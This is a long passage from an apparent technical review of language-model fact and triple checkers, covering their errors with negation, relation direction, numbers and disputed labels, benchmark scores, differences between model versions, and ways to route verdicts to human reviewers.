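Recent models still make mistakes with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models ordinary questions and then negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, the answer stayed the same in 37% to 71% of cases, so a model might still answer "Madrid". The researchers traced successful negation to parts of the network that suppress the original answer and promote another favoured one, such as "Paris". These models had to recall facts, whereas a checker only has to compare a claim with the passage it is given, so its error rate could be much lower.

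Findings differ on how hard negation is for checkers to detect. Kwok and colleagues found it the hardest kind of change to detect in medical answers. In *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 put one error into each correct answer about meeting transcripts, and an automatic evaluator scored the altered answers. Negated or inverted claims were among the easiest errors to detect.

| Error added to the answer | Caught | Detection rate |
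|---|---|---|
| Statement credited to the wrong speaker | 93 of 95 | 98% |
| Claim negated or inverted | 55 of 58 | 95% |
| Number changed | 44 of 56 | 79% |

The way researchers chose their examples may explain the disagreement. Kwok and colleagues changed only a word or so in each answer, and kept only the altered answers that a language model had wrongly preferred to the correct ones. The reversed claims about meetings were not filtered this way and may have been easier to spot. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the ranking from one test will hold for another subject.

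### The direction of a relation

Reversing a triple can make a true claim false, as when *Niels Bohr – father of – Aage Bohr* becomes *Aage Bohr – father of – Niels Bohr*. Adam and Kliegr cite a 2023 evaluation in which ChatGPT detected such reversals only 30% of the time. That model is now several generations old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

They say they included asymmetric relations in BioRED-Verify because of this finding. But none of the false triples swaps the subject and object, and a correlation normally holds in both directions. The test therefore cannot show whether the checker notices a reversal.

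In *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) tested how well five small open models identify the direction of a relation, using 5,457 sentences. For each sentence, a model chose between a relation, its inverse and an unrelated relation. They asked every question in both directions, so a model that understood the sentence should have done equally well in both.

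On sentences from the FewRel collection, the average score was 35 out of 100 in one direction and 54 in the other. On sentences from TekGen, the scores were 56 and 55, a difference that could easily be chance. Replacing the names with invented ones lowered the FewRel average by about three points, so familiar names may have helped a little. Adding definitions of the relations did not reliably help.

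Some of these errors may come from unclear questions. One question uses a sentence about Niels Bohr and his son Aage and asks for the relation "from" Aage "to" Niels. The expected answer is "child", since Aage is Niels's child. But another version of the question defines "child" to mean that the subject has the object as a child, which would make "father" the right answer. A checker could likewise accept or reject a triple such as *Aage – child – Niels*, depending on how it interprets "child".

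Writing the triple as a sentence removes this ambiguity. *DocIE@XLLM25* (2025), which describes a system for extracting triples from documents, reports that models often swapped the subject and object. Asking the model to describe each triple in ordinary language made extraction more accurate, though the paper gives no figure for the gain. The same step might help the triple checker, whose false confirmations were mostly of triples that the abstract only partly supported.

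Errors also depend on how the passage is structured. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes a test in which one sentence linked two people to the same object through different actions, such as one person preparing food and another eating it. Even large models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1, regularly confused who did what. Most models were nearly perfect when the two facts were in separate sentences. Medical abstracts often compress results in a similar way, for example by reporting in one sentence that one drug raised blood pressure and another lowered it.

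### Names, vague relations and mismatched dates

Ma and colleagues give one of the few counts of errors by cause. Their system, SHARP, checks triples by using the model Qwen3-Max to direct searches of both a knowledge graph and the web. They tested it on 1,000 triples, half of them false, from each of two collections and classified every error. FB15K-237 comes from Freebase, an older general-purpose graph, and Wikidata5M-Ind contains many obscure entities.

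| Main cause of the error | FB15K-237 | Wikidata5M-Ind |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing or not found | 37 | 10 |
| Relation broader or narrower than the evidence | 25 | 11 |
| False triple accepted because it seemed plausible | 18 | 4 |
| Entity names or identifiers confused | 12 | 14 |
| Conflict between the graph's labels and the text | 11 | 5 |
| Dates or context did not match | 6 | 13 |
| Other | 19 | 6 |
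| **Total** | **128** | **63** |

Confused names caused 9% of the errors on FB15K-237 and 22% on Wikidata5M-Ind, but the number of such errors hardly changed. Their share rose because most other kinds of error became rarer, although the number of errors caused by dates and context doubled. These figures are not error rates for each kind of claim, because the table does not show how many triples had ambiguous names or involved dates.

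Reworded names also caused some of the triple checker's missed confirmations. Adam and Kliegr report "several" such cases but give no count, so the share of the 955 misses that reworded names caused is unknown.

Vague relations can lead a checker to accept unsupported claims or reject supported ones. It may reject a broad claim because the passage states something more specific. In an example from *Beyond Questions*, a description of the Ramal de Braga, a Portuguese railway, covered its connections, operator and length, but the judge would not accept that its type was "branch line" because this was not stated explicitly. General relations such as "type", "is a" and "located in" were prominent among the claims that the judge left undecided. They are also among the most common relations in the collection, so this does not show that the judge fails on them more often.

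The opposite error is to accept a claim that goes further than the passage. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes a language model used to check whether edits to a text preserved the facts. It detected 24.1% of 957 edits that changed the scope of a claim, but only 8.8% of 794 edits that changed its strength. An earlier version of the check kept an edit only if the model classified it as widening the claim. The model rejected all 12 verified strength edits, and each time its output described the change but dismissed it as unimportant. A triple checker with the same weakness could accept *coffee – causes – insomnia* from a passage that reports only an association.

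BioRED-Verify does not test such cases because it leaves out BioRED's broad "association" relation. Knowledge graphs contain many relations of this kind, and the 88% and 44% figures do not apply to them.

Ma and colleagues also compared SHARP with Qwen3-Max alone on six categories of relation: classification, human, geography, time, culture and organisation. SHARP had the higher F1 in every category. They caution that the categories may differ in size and difficulty, so the comparison does not show that the improvement was equally large in each.

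### Numbers and dates

Claims about numbers often require calculation as well as reading. *TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) pairs 304 real claims from 41 fact-checking organisations with 400 sets of yearly statistics on subjects such as emissions and economic growth. Strong and Vlachos avoided claims that a single lookup or simple sum could settle. A system had to choose the relevant statistics, countries and years, then decide whether the data supported the claim, refuted it, gave conflicting evidence or was insufficient to decide.

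Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly classified 63.6% of the test claims and GPT-5.2 62.9%. About 54% of the claims in the collection were false, so a system that always answered "refuted" would have scored only about ten points lower.

These scores combine retrieval errors with errors of judgement. Gemini scored only 28 out of 100 for choosing the right statistics and years. The choice of years can decide the verdict. Gemini used data from 1990 to 2019 to check a claim that Boris Johnson made in 2021 about emissions and growth in the United Kingdom, and judged it to be supported. The annotators included 2020, when the pandemic changed the figures, and disagreed. A checker that receives a fixed passage does not have to choose the years, but it still has to check whether the passage and the claim cover the same period.

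Claims that leave out dates also cause trouble. One triple in the test by Ma and colleagues links the American footballer Dat Nguyen, who was born in 1975, with a Texas A&M football entry that refers to the 1930s. SHARP rejected the triple because the dates were impossible, but the collection labels it true. The label may reflect a looser link between a player and a college's team, or it may be a mistake, but either way the apparent error is a disagreement about what the triple means.

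### Support spread over several sentences

An abstract may name a drug in its first sentence but call it only "the treatment" when reporting its effect in the last. A checker then has to connect the two sentences to confirm the triple.

It is unclear how often this causes a miss. The small entailment model, which read one sentence at a time, had far lower recall than Llama 3 70B, but the two models also differ in size and training. The results in *Slot Machines* show that separate sentences can even help, provided each one states a complete fact. BioRED marks where each entity appears, so an evaluator could compare recall on triples whose entities share a sentence with recall on the rest.

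### Reporting results by group

An overall score depends on the mix of claims as well as on the checker. Suppose two collections each contain 1,000 supported and 1,000 unsupported triples, drawn from two BioRED-Verify groups in different proportions. Even if the checker's error rates within each group stay the same, its overall score can differ between the collections.

| Mix of triples | Precision | Recall |
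|---|---|---|
| 80% positive variant–disease, 20% negative chemical–disease | 76% | 70% |
| 20% positive variant–disease, 80% negative chemical–disease | 83% | 28% |

An evaluator should therefore publish the counts for each group, including correct rejections, so that others can work out what to expect from their own collection. If group *g* contains *s* supported and *u* unsupported claims, and the checker's recall and false positive rate in that group are *r* and *f*, then

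overall precision = Σ(*s* × *r*) / [Σ(*s* × *r*) + Σ(*u* × *f*)]

overall recall = Σ(*s* × *r*) / Σ*s*

where Σ adds up the results for all the groups. Precision percentages alone are not enough for this calculation, because they already depend on how many claims in each group had support.

Each group also needs enough examples. About 100 supported claims are enough to measure recall to within 10 percentage points, and about 400 to within 5. Measuring precision can take many more, because only confirmed claims count towards it. Of the 278 supported and 278 unsupported claims of negative correlation between chemicals and diseases, only 38 were confirmed. If a group is too small, the evaluator can collect more examples or combine it with a similar group, but should still publish the separate counts.

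False claims need to be grouped separately, by what makes them false. The benchmark in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* uses 19 kinds of edit, including wrong dates, negation, exaggeration and reversed cause and effect. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) also includes edits that leave a true claim true. For one kind of number edit, its validation set has 273 altered claims that remain true and 273 that become false. Testing a checker on both kinds of claim shows whether it interprets the number correctly or rejects any claim whose wording differs from the source.

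## How errors vary with the model and its version

The 88% precision and 44% recall on BioRED-Verify are for one 2024 model, Llama 3 70B. Another model given the same claims and passages may confirm more or fewer claims and make different errors. Since 2024, the best scores on the main public test of such checkers have risen by only about two percentage points. Models with similar scores still differ widely in what share of their errors are false confirmations rather than missed ones.

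### Three Llama models on everyday sentences

For their second test, Adam and Kliegr used 1,000 pairs from SNLI, a collection of 570,000 pairs of everyday sentences. Each pair is labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral, where neutral means that the first sentence doesn't settle whether the second is true. Llama 3 8B chose the right label for 65.8% of the pairs, Llama 3 70B for 86.7% and Llama 3.1 405B for 89.5%. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

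The table converts their counts so that "entailment" means supported and the other two labels mean unsupported.

| Model | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Neutral pairs accepted as support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 94% | 41% | 248 of 310 |
| Llama 3 70B | 83% | 94% | 10% | 63 of 310 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 89% | 93% | 6% | 38 of 310 |

Recall hardly changed with model size, so the larger models were better almost entirely because they made fewer false confirmations. The smallest model usually recognised contradictions, accepting only 23 of the 344 contradictory pairs, but it mistook four-fifths of the neutral pairs for support. This would do great harm in a checker that reads search results, which often neither support nor contradict the claim.

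Adam and Kliegr conclude that the 70B model offers the best trade-off between size and performance, since accuracy rose by 21 points from the smallest model to the 70B model and by only 3 from the 70B model to the largest. The step to the largest model matters more if the aim is to avoid false confirmations, which fell from 67 to 40. If the error rates stayed the same and the evidence supported only one claim in ten, precision would be 20% for the smallest model, 51% for the 70B model and 63% for the largest.

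The largest model also came from a later release, so the test cannot separate the effect of size from that of version. Good results on one task also do not reliably predict good results on another. Llama 3 70B found 94% of the supported pairs here but only 44% of the supported triples in BioRED-Verify.

### Small models with identical evidence

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, November 2026) compares three small models that can run on a laptop. Each model received the same prompt and the same five sentences per claim. The 2,035 claims came from SciFact and from CliniFact, a collection of claims from clinical research. The models could answer "support", "contradict" or "not enough evidence", and the main score was macro-F1 over these three answers.

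| Model | Macro-F1 | Precision of "support" | Recall of "support" | False confirmations among 1,177 unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.79 | 94% | 63% | 37 (3%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 87% | 74% | 97 (8%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 75% | 82% | 236 (20%) |

Qwen3 has clearly the highest macro-F1, mainly because it does better on the "contradict" label, which applies to only 152 claims but counts for a third of the score. A checker that only adds references does not need to distinguish contradicted claims from open ones. When those two labels are merged, the large gap disappears, and balanced accuracy is about 80% for Qwen3, 83% for Llama and 81% for Mistral. The models still differ in strictness. Qwen3 makes the fewest false confirmations but misses the most supported claims, while Mistral does the opposite.

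Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues also tried to reduce errors by requiring a second model to agree. A small entailment model classified the same sentences, and the system returned "support" or "contradict" only when both models gave that answer, and "not enough evidence" otherwise. Macro-F1 fell for all three models, to 0.74, 0.67 and 0.60.

| Model | Precision of "support", alone | Precision with agreement | Recall alone | Recall with agreement |
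|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 94% | 94% | 63% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 91% | 74% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 82% | 82% | 62% |

The rule raised precision for Llama and Mistral, but switching to Qwen3 alone worked better than adding a second model, giving higher precision and recall than either pair.

The second model gave a firm verdict on 978 of the 1,025 claims that the evidence could not settle, partly because the system ignored how strongly the model had favoured "neutral". The agreement rule corrected 11 of Qwen3's wrong verdicts but overturned 133 right ones. A more accurate second model might give a better result.

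### The LLM-AggreFact benchmark

For larger and newer models, the most widely used test is LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced. It now combines eleven collections of claims, most of them sentences from summaries and answers written by language models. Human annotators marked whether a given document supports each claim. They marked 78% of the 29,320 claims in the test set as supported.

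The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, calculated for each collection and then averaged. Every collection counts equally, although the smallest has 358 claims and the largest 16,371. According to *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, systems take the test zero-shot, without adjusting the cut-off for each collection.

*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) restates scores for three leading general models of 2024: 75.3% for GPT-4, 75.9% for GPT-4o and 77.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, trained for this task, scored 77.4%.

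By November 2026, the best entry on the published leaderboard, nimble-v4-max, had reached 79.45%. The top five entries are all "decision models", which return one of a fixed set of answers with a probability and write no text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 79.51% for a system that combines two decision models with a general language model.

A lead of 0.06 points has no practical significance. The 95% interval for GauntletScore runs from 78.5% to 80.5%. One of the eleven collections, AggreFact-CNN, contains only 57 unsupported claims, so changing the verdict on one of them moves the overall average by 0.08 points.

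A high score may also come partly from training on similar examples. Rao and colleagues trained a small model (1 billion parameters) on LLM-AggreFact's development set, the part of the benchmark meant for building and adjusting systems. The model scored 78.1% on the test set, above GPT-4o, but only 64.7% on SciFact, which was not in its training data.

### Similar scores with different errors

Balanced accuracy averages two rates: the share of supported claims a checker confirms and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A checker can therefore offset many false confirmations by missing few supported claims. Hobbs and Hinson measured both rates for GauntletScore and for each of its three models, which they call readers, on a sample of 2,992 test claims.

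| Checker | Supported claims confirmed | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A, a decision model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Reader B, a decision model | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Reader C, a general frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore, all three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

Reader A and Reader C are one point apart in balanced accuracy, but they would create different work for reviewers. On 1,000 claims, half of them supported, Reader A would falsely confirm about 161 and miss about 53 supported claims. Reader C would falsely confirm about 103 and miss about 102. Reader C would be better for a reference database whose staff cannot review every confirmation, while Reader A might be better for finding at least one reference per claim.

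Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore and own shares in it. They have published GauntletScore's verdict on every test claim, so others can check its overall score. But nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison or tell which frontier model Reader C is, because Hobbs and Hinson have not published the code or named the three readers.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares OpenAI's frontier model GPT-6 Astra, working zero-shot, with a decision model called Jev on the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact's development set.

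| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Jev 1.13.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, averaged over the eleven collections | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Precision | 89% | 84% |
| Recall | 73% | 82% |
| False positive rate | 14.1% | 23.2% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $8.93 | $0.05 |

GPT-6 Astra wrongly confirmed 28 of the 198 unsupported claims, and Jev wrongly confirmed 46. That difference in false positive rates is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference in the models' balanced accuracy could easily be chance.

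GPT-6 Astra's 73.8% does not mean it is worse than the models of 2024, because these 495 claims were probably harder than the full test set. Jev scored 78.7% on the full set but only 73.3% here. The prompt also barred GPT-6 Astra from writing out any reasoning, and the model used no internal reasoning on most claims. A higher reasoning effort setting lowered its false positive rate only to 13.1%, but Do Rosario and Atef did not try a prompt that invites reasoning. They work for a company that sells claim checking and is a customer of both models' makers.

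In both studies, the general frontier model was stricter than the decision models. This is limited evidence of a pattern, because Hobbs and Hinson's unnamed readers may include the same models. Strictness also depends on the prompt. GPT-6 Astra was told to reject a claim if any important part was missing from the evidence, and a more lenient instruction might have produced more confirmations of both kinds.

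### Errors in the labels

Some of the remaining errors come from the human labels, which can be wrong or open to dispute. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 collections, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact. Four language models judged every example. When a model disagreed with the label, other language-model judges assessed its reasoning, and the examples that passed went to human readers.

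The readers examined 344 examples in this way, at about four minutes each. Of these, 117 (6.7% of the whole set) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. The model was clearly wrong in only 68. One ambiguous claim was supported only if the reader knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.

Most of the corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". Supported examples rose from 872 to 897 even though ambiguous ones were removed, while unsupported examples fell from 869 to 693. Some apparent false confirmations in these benchmarks are therefore correct, and published precision figures may be somewhat too low. The change was greatest in AggreFact-CNN, where the review reduced the number of unsupported examples from 47 to 21. GauntletScore has its largest lead over other systems on that collection.

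Seo and colleagues scored several models before and after correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples. The scores are macro-F1 for the two labels, and the last column shows the share of the gap to a perfect score that disappeared.

| Model | Before | After | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 78.1 | 34% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 29% |
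| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 42% |

Disputed labels accounted for more than two-fifths of the shortfall for the two strongest models and a fifth for the weakest. In the ranking of the nine checkers compared, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, and o1 rose from third to second.

These shares are probably too high as estimates of label error alone. Language models were used to select the examples that people inspected, so a wrong label that matched all four models' answers stayed in the set. Removing ambiguous examples also makes the test easier, but a checker in real use will still encounter ambiguous claims. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the full collections, because they had filtered and rebalanced the examples first.

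A careful reading can count as a mistake, as in one error that Adam and Kliegr attribute to Llama 3.1 405B. The first of two sentences describes an overly dramatic couple posing for a picture in which an "angry" man "chokes" a woman. The second states that a man chokes a woman. The annotators had marked the pair as entailment, but the model answered "contradiction" because the quotation marks in the first sentence suggest that the couple are only pretending. "Neutral" might be a fairer answer than either.

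When a model and a label disagree, either may be wrong. Rao and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini on the development set of LLM-AggreFact, and its verdicts differed from about 21% of the labels. They left those examples out of their training data and did not investigate them.

### Checkers that disagree with each other

Two checkers can give different verdicts on the same claim, and faulty labels cannot explain the difference. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared five checkers on LLM-AggreFact's development set, splitting its largest collection into four to make 14 collections. The two best checkers were the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, with a balanced accuracy of 77.4%, and GPT-4 Turbo, with 76.2%.

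For each collection, Godbole and Jia took all the claims that at least one of the two checkers had marked as unsupported and calculated the share that both had marked. This share was below 65% in nine of the 14 collections and below 50% in five. A developer looking for weaknesses in a chatbot could therefore find very different problems depending on which checker they used.

The checkers' strictness also changed with the material, so a checker that is strict on one collection may not be strict on another. On ExpertQA, a collection of answers to experts' questions, GPT-4 Turbo confirmed 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones. MiniCheck's rates were nearly the reverse, so the two had the same balanced accuracy.

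Such differences matter when people use a checker to estimate how often a system produces unsupported claims. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo and a small version of MiniCheck had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the lowest error rate among the systems by about 12 points and MiniCheck overestimated it by about 11.

The five checkers shared one weakness, a reliance on matching words. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from the document. They also tended to reject supported claims that used different wording. A newer model may therefore repeat some of an older model's mistakes. GPT-6 Astra and Jev were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims in their comparison, about three times as many as independent errors would produce. Faulty labels may account for some of these shared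 errors.

Godbole and Jia advise users to check a sample by hand whenever they apply a checker to a new kind of material. The same precaution makes sense when the model changes, because neither the new model's leaderboard score nor the old model's error rates show what errors the new one will make on a particular collection.

### Measuring again after each change

An operator can keep error rates comparable over time by using a fixed version of the model and remeasuring precision and recall after every change. Hosted models require some care because a general name may refer to the newest version. Do Rosario and Atef specified the version of Jev in every request, since its software otherwise defaults to a version that can change without notice. A company can also withdraw an old version, but an operator can keep a copy of a model such as Llama 3, whose files anyone can download, and repeat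 the test years later.

The prompt and the surrounding software need the same treatment as the model. Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt for Llama 3.3 70B, which raised its score on the cleaned set from 78.1 to 84.8, almost as high as o1's score without examples. A version of MiniCheck scored unexpectedly low in tests by do Rosario and Atef, who left it out of their comparison because they could not tell whether the model or their own software was responsible.

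Reports on the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck differ even more. On SciFact, Seo and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 89.8, while Rao and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 50.0%, no better than giving every claim the same verdict. The first result covers only 89 selected claims and the two measures are different, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. An operator who relied on either figure could be badly misled.

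Small changes in a score may not be meaningful. Jev changed its verdict on 7 of the 495 claims between two runs, and its balanced accuracy changed by 0.8 points, more than the gap between Jev and GPT-6 Astra. In the collection with only four unsupported claims, Jev's balanced accuracy rose from 79.0% to 92.7%, almost entirely because it changed its verdict on one of those four. Do Rosario and Atef could not fully document the earlier run, so a difference in set-up may have caused some of the changes.

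A useful test set therefore needs many unsupported claims. Do Rosario and Atef had 198, enough to show that Jev and GPT-6 Astra had different false positive rates. Godbole and Jia found that having too few can make corrected estimates much less accurate than uncorrected ones. They used known error rates to correct a checker's estimates of how often different systems produced unsupported claims. On one collection of news summaries, the uncorrected estimates were off by an average of 4.5 percentage points. After a correction based on the most accurate system, which had produced very few unsupported claims, they were off by 65.6 points.

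A person comparing an old version with a new one on fresh claims needs to read only the claims on which the two disagree, because on the rest they are either both right or both wrong. Jev and GPT-6 Astra disagreed on 75 of their 495 claims, so this would have cut the reading by 85%. These disagreements show which version makes fewer false confirmations and which misses fewer supported claims, but not the precision or recall of either.

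To measure both precision and recall, an operator needs a random sample of confirmed claims and another of unconfirmed ones. Suppose the new version confirms 1,000 of 5,000 claims, and 180 of 200 sampled confirmations are right. Precision is then about 90%, so about 900 of the confirmations are correct. If 30 of 200 sampled unconfirmed claims have support in the passages the checker read, about 600 of the 4,000 unconfirmed claims are misses. Recall is about 900 out of 1,500, or 60%. An operator who samples only the confirmations would not notice if a stricter new version missed many more supported claims.

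## Which verdicts to send to human reviewers

If people can't review every verdict, the operator has to choose which ones they read, and they can find errors only in those. The table compares six choices using the triple checker's results on BioRED-Verify, where its 3,438 verdicts included 107 false confirmations and 955 missed confirmations. The comparison assumes that reviewers notice every error in the verdicts they read.

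| What people review | Verdicts to read | Errors they can find | Errors they cannot find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3,438 | All 107 false and 955 missed confirmations | None |
| Confirmations only | 871 | All 107 false confirmations | All 955 missed confirmations |
| Middle answers, "some indications" | Not published | Missed confirmations that got this answer | All false confirmations, and the other missed ones |
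| Disagreements with a second checker | Depends on the second checker | Errors that only one checker makes | Errors that both checkers make |
| Confirmations of the weakest claim type | 266 | 65 false confirmations | 42 false and 955 missed confirmations |
| A random sample of confirmations | 200 | About 25 false confirmations | About 82 false and 955 missed confirmations |

In a live system, reviewers who read only the passages that the checker read cannot find support that the search missed, even if they review every verdict.

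### Confirmations and middle answers

People who review only confirmations can remove entries but not add any. Precision can rise, but recall can only stay the same or fall.

On BioRED-Verify, reviewers who check confirmations would find one error in every eight verdicts. Unconfirmed verdicts are wrong more often (955 of 2,567, or 37%), though a missed confirmation usually does less harm. If only 10% of claims had support, and the model's error rates on supported and unsupported claims stayed the same, 56% of confirmations would be wrong, compared with 6% of unconfirmed verdicts.

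The triple checker confirms a claim only when it gives its most definite answer, "direct proof", so any false confirmations are among those answers. Reviewing the middle answers can only recover missed confirmations.

Adam and Kliegr do not report how many triples got the middle answer, "some indications", but their test on everyday sentences gives a rough idea of the yield from reviewing them. Llama 3 70B answered "neutral" for 242 pairs, 9 of which the annotators had marked as supported. A reviewer who read all 242 would have corrected 9 of the model's 20 missed confirmations and none of its 67 false confirmations. "Some indications" suggests more evidence than "neutral" does, so the yield for triples may be closer to the one in four that Thakur and colleagues found for GPT-4o's "partial support" ratings.

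### Low-confidence verdicts

A numerical confidence score can flag doubtful confirmations as well as doubtful rejections. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Their checker searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the confidence score.

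The checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was only 60.5%, while the raters' was 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

These percentages imply that the checker made about 236 errors, of which 111 were on the low-confidence sentences. The other 125 were on higher-confidence sentences, which no reviewer would have seen, so even perfect reviewers could have raised accuracy only to 93.5%. The actual raters made about 80 errors on the 280 sentences, for a net gain of about 31 correct verdicts. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new material.

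A later, broader test was less encouraging. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected human and model answers to 3,957 questions on subjects such as factual accuracy, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–model pairing. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination with hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

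An ideal rule that used the human answer whenever only the human answer was right would have raised accuracy from Claude Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. But Sonnet's stated confidence was a poor guide to which of its answers were wrong. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Shi and colleagues deliberately picked tasks on which models do badly, so the result may be too pessimistic for ordinary claim checking.

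### Nine ways to combine models and people

Another option is to run two automatic checkers and send people only the claims on which the checkers disagree. *Knowledge graph validation by integrating LLMs and human-in-the-loop* (Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of this, using the Computer Science Knowledge Graph, which software extracts from 6.7 million papers. A typical triple in the graph is *support vector machine – outperforms – decision tree*.

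Two automatic filters already screen these triples. The first is a trained classifier that checks triples found in fewer than five papers. Triples found in five or more count as reliable. The second rejects any triple whose entity types do not fit its relation.

The test set has 3,600 triples in six equal groups. Three groups contain triples that the filters accepted, and these groups differ in the number of source papers per triple. Two contain triples that were rejected, one group for each filter, and the last contains randomly altered triples. Three senior researchers labelled every triple as correct or incorrect, and the majority vote became the reference label. Precision and recall here depend on whether a triple is correct, not on whether a passage supports it.

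Tsaneva and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B triples in batches of 100, without evidence passages. The models had to judge from memory whether each triple was correct, so the results measure what the models know rather than how well they read a source. Each model judged every batch three times, and the majority verdict counted. An earlier workshop paper by the same team, *Enhancing Scientific Knowledge Graph Generation Pipelines with LLMs and Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), includes the prompt for GPT-4o. The prompt contains instructions to think step by step but return only the verdicts, which leaves no room for written reasoning.

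The table shows all nine workflows. Where a workflow includes a language model, the ranges cover the three models.

| Workflow | Precision | Recall | F1 | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing filters alone | 75% | 79% | 77% | 0 |
| 1. People replace the filters | 88% | 87% | 87% | 3,600 |
| 2. People review every triple that the filters accept | 93% | 71% | 81% | 1,800 |
| 3. People review only the accepted triples with few source papers | 83% | 77% | 80% | 600 |
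| 4. As in 3, and a model reviews the other accepted triples | 85–90% | 66–73% | 76–79% | 600 |
| 5. A model rechecks triples with few source papers, and people settle its disagreements with the filters | 78–80% | 82–86% | 81–82% | 423–444 |
| 6. As in 5, but only for triples that the classifier rejected | 75% | 83–87% | 79–81% | 158–331 |
| 7. A model reviews every triple that the filters accept | 80–87% | 62–73% | 72–76% | 0 |
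| 8. As in 5, but the model settles the disagreements | 72–78% | 77–87% | 77–80% | 0 |
| 9. A model replaces the filters | 58–70% | 70–89% | 70–71% | 0 |

Models did worst on their own. In workflow 9, GPT-4o had 70% precision and 70% recall, Claude had 61% precision and 85% recall, and Llama had 58% precision and 89% recall. All three had a lower F1 than the existing filters.

Workflow 5 used human effort most efficiently. With 423 to 444 human judgements, it raised F1 from 77% to 81–82%, about as high as workflow 2 with 1,800. The published percentages imply that the number of wrong verdicts fell from about 810 to about 650. Workflow 5 could not correct about half of the original errors because it did not recheck the groups of triples that contained them. For example, it did not send triples found in five or more papers to the model, although roughly one in five of them was wrong.

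An operator can also apply the disagreement rule to only the classifier's rejections or only its acceptances. Workflow 6 applies the rule to rejections, to recover correct triples, so it raised recall and left precision at 75%. For medical databases, Tsaneva and colleagues suggest having people settle disagreements only over triples about to be added. This would also suit the triple checker, since its false confirmations are the main concern.

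### Simulated and actual reviewers

In this first experiment, the "reviewer" for each triple was picked at random from the three experts who had originally labelled it. This gave the reviewers an advantage, because their own votes had helped to set the reference labels. An expert's vote could differ from the label only if the three had split, and then only one time in three.

In a second, more realistic experiment, Tsaneva and colleagues had four advanced PhD researchers judge 600 of the triples. The researchers could open the source papers and search the literature. One researcher judged each triple and consulted a second when in doubt, and a third broke ties.

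| Workflow, second experiment | Precision | Recall | F1 | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing filters alone | 73% | 77% | 75% | 0 |
| 2. People review every triple that the filters accept | 81% | 42% | 56% | 300 |
| 5. People settle disagreements | 74–77% | 77–83% | 77–79% | 61–75 |
| 8. The model settles disagreements | 72–78% | 76–85% | 77–79% | 0 |

Human review after the filters raised precision by eight points but cut recall from 77% to 42%. By our calculation, the reviewers removed about 53 of the 81 incorrect triples that the filters had accepted, but also about 100 of the 219 correct ones. Tsaneva and colleagues suggest that the new reviewers' lower seniority may partly explain this. Some of the reference labels may also be wrong, since the new reviewers could look up what the papers said.

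The comparison between workflows 5 and 8 matters more for choosing what to review, because they differ only in who settles disagreements. In the simulation, human judgement added two to four points of F1, depending on the model. With the recruited reviewers, it added one point for Llama and nothing for GPT-4o and Claude. The second model's verdicts alone produced nearly all the improvement.

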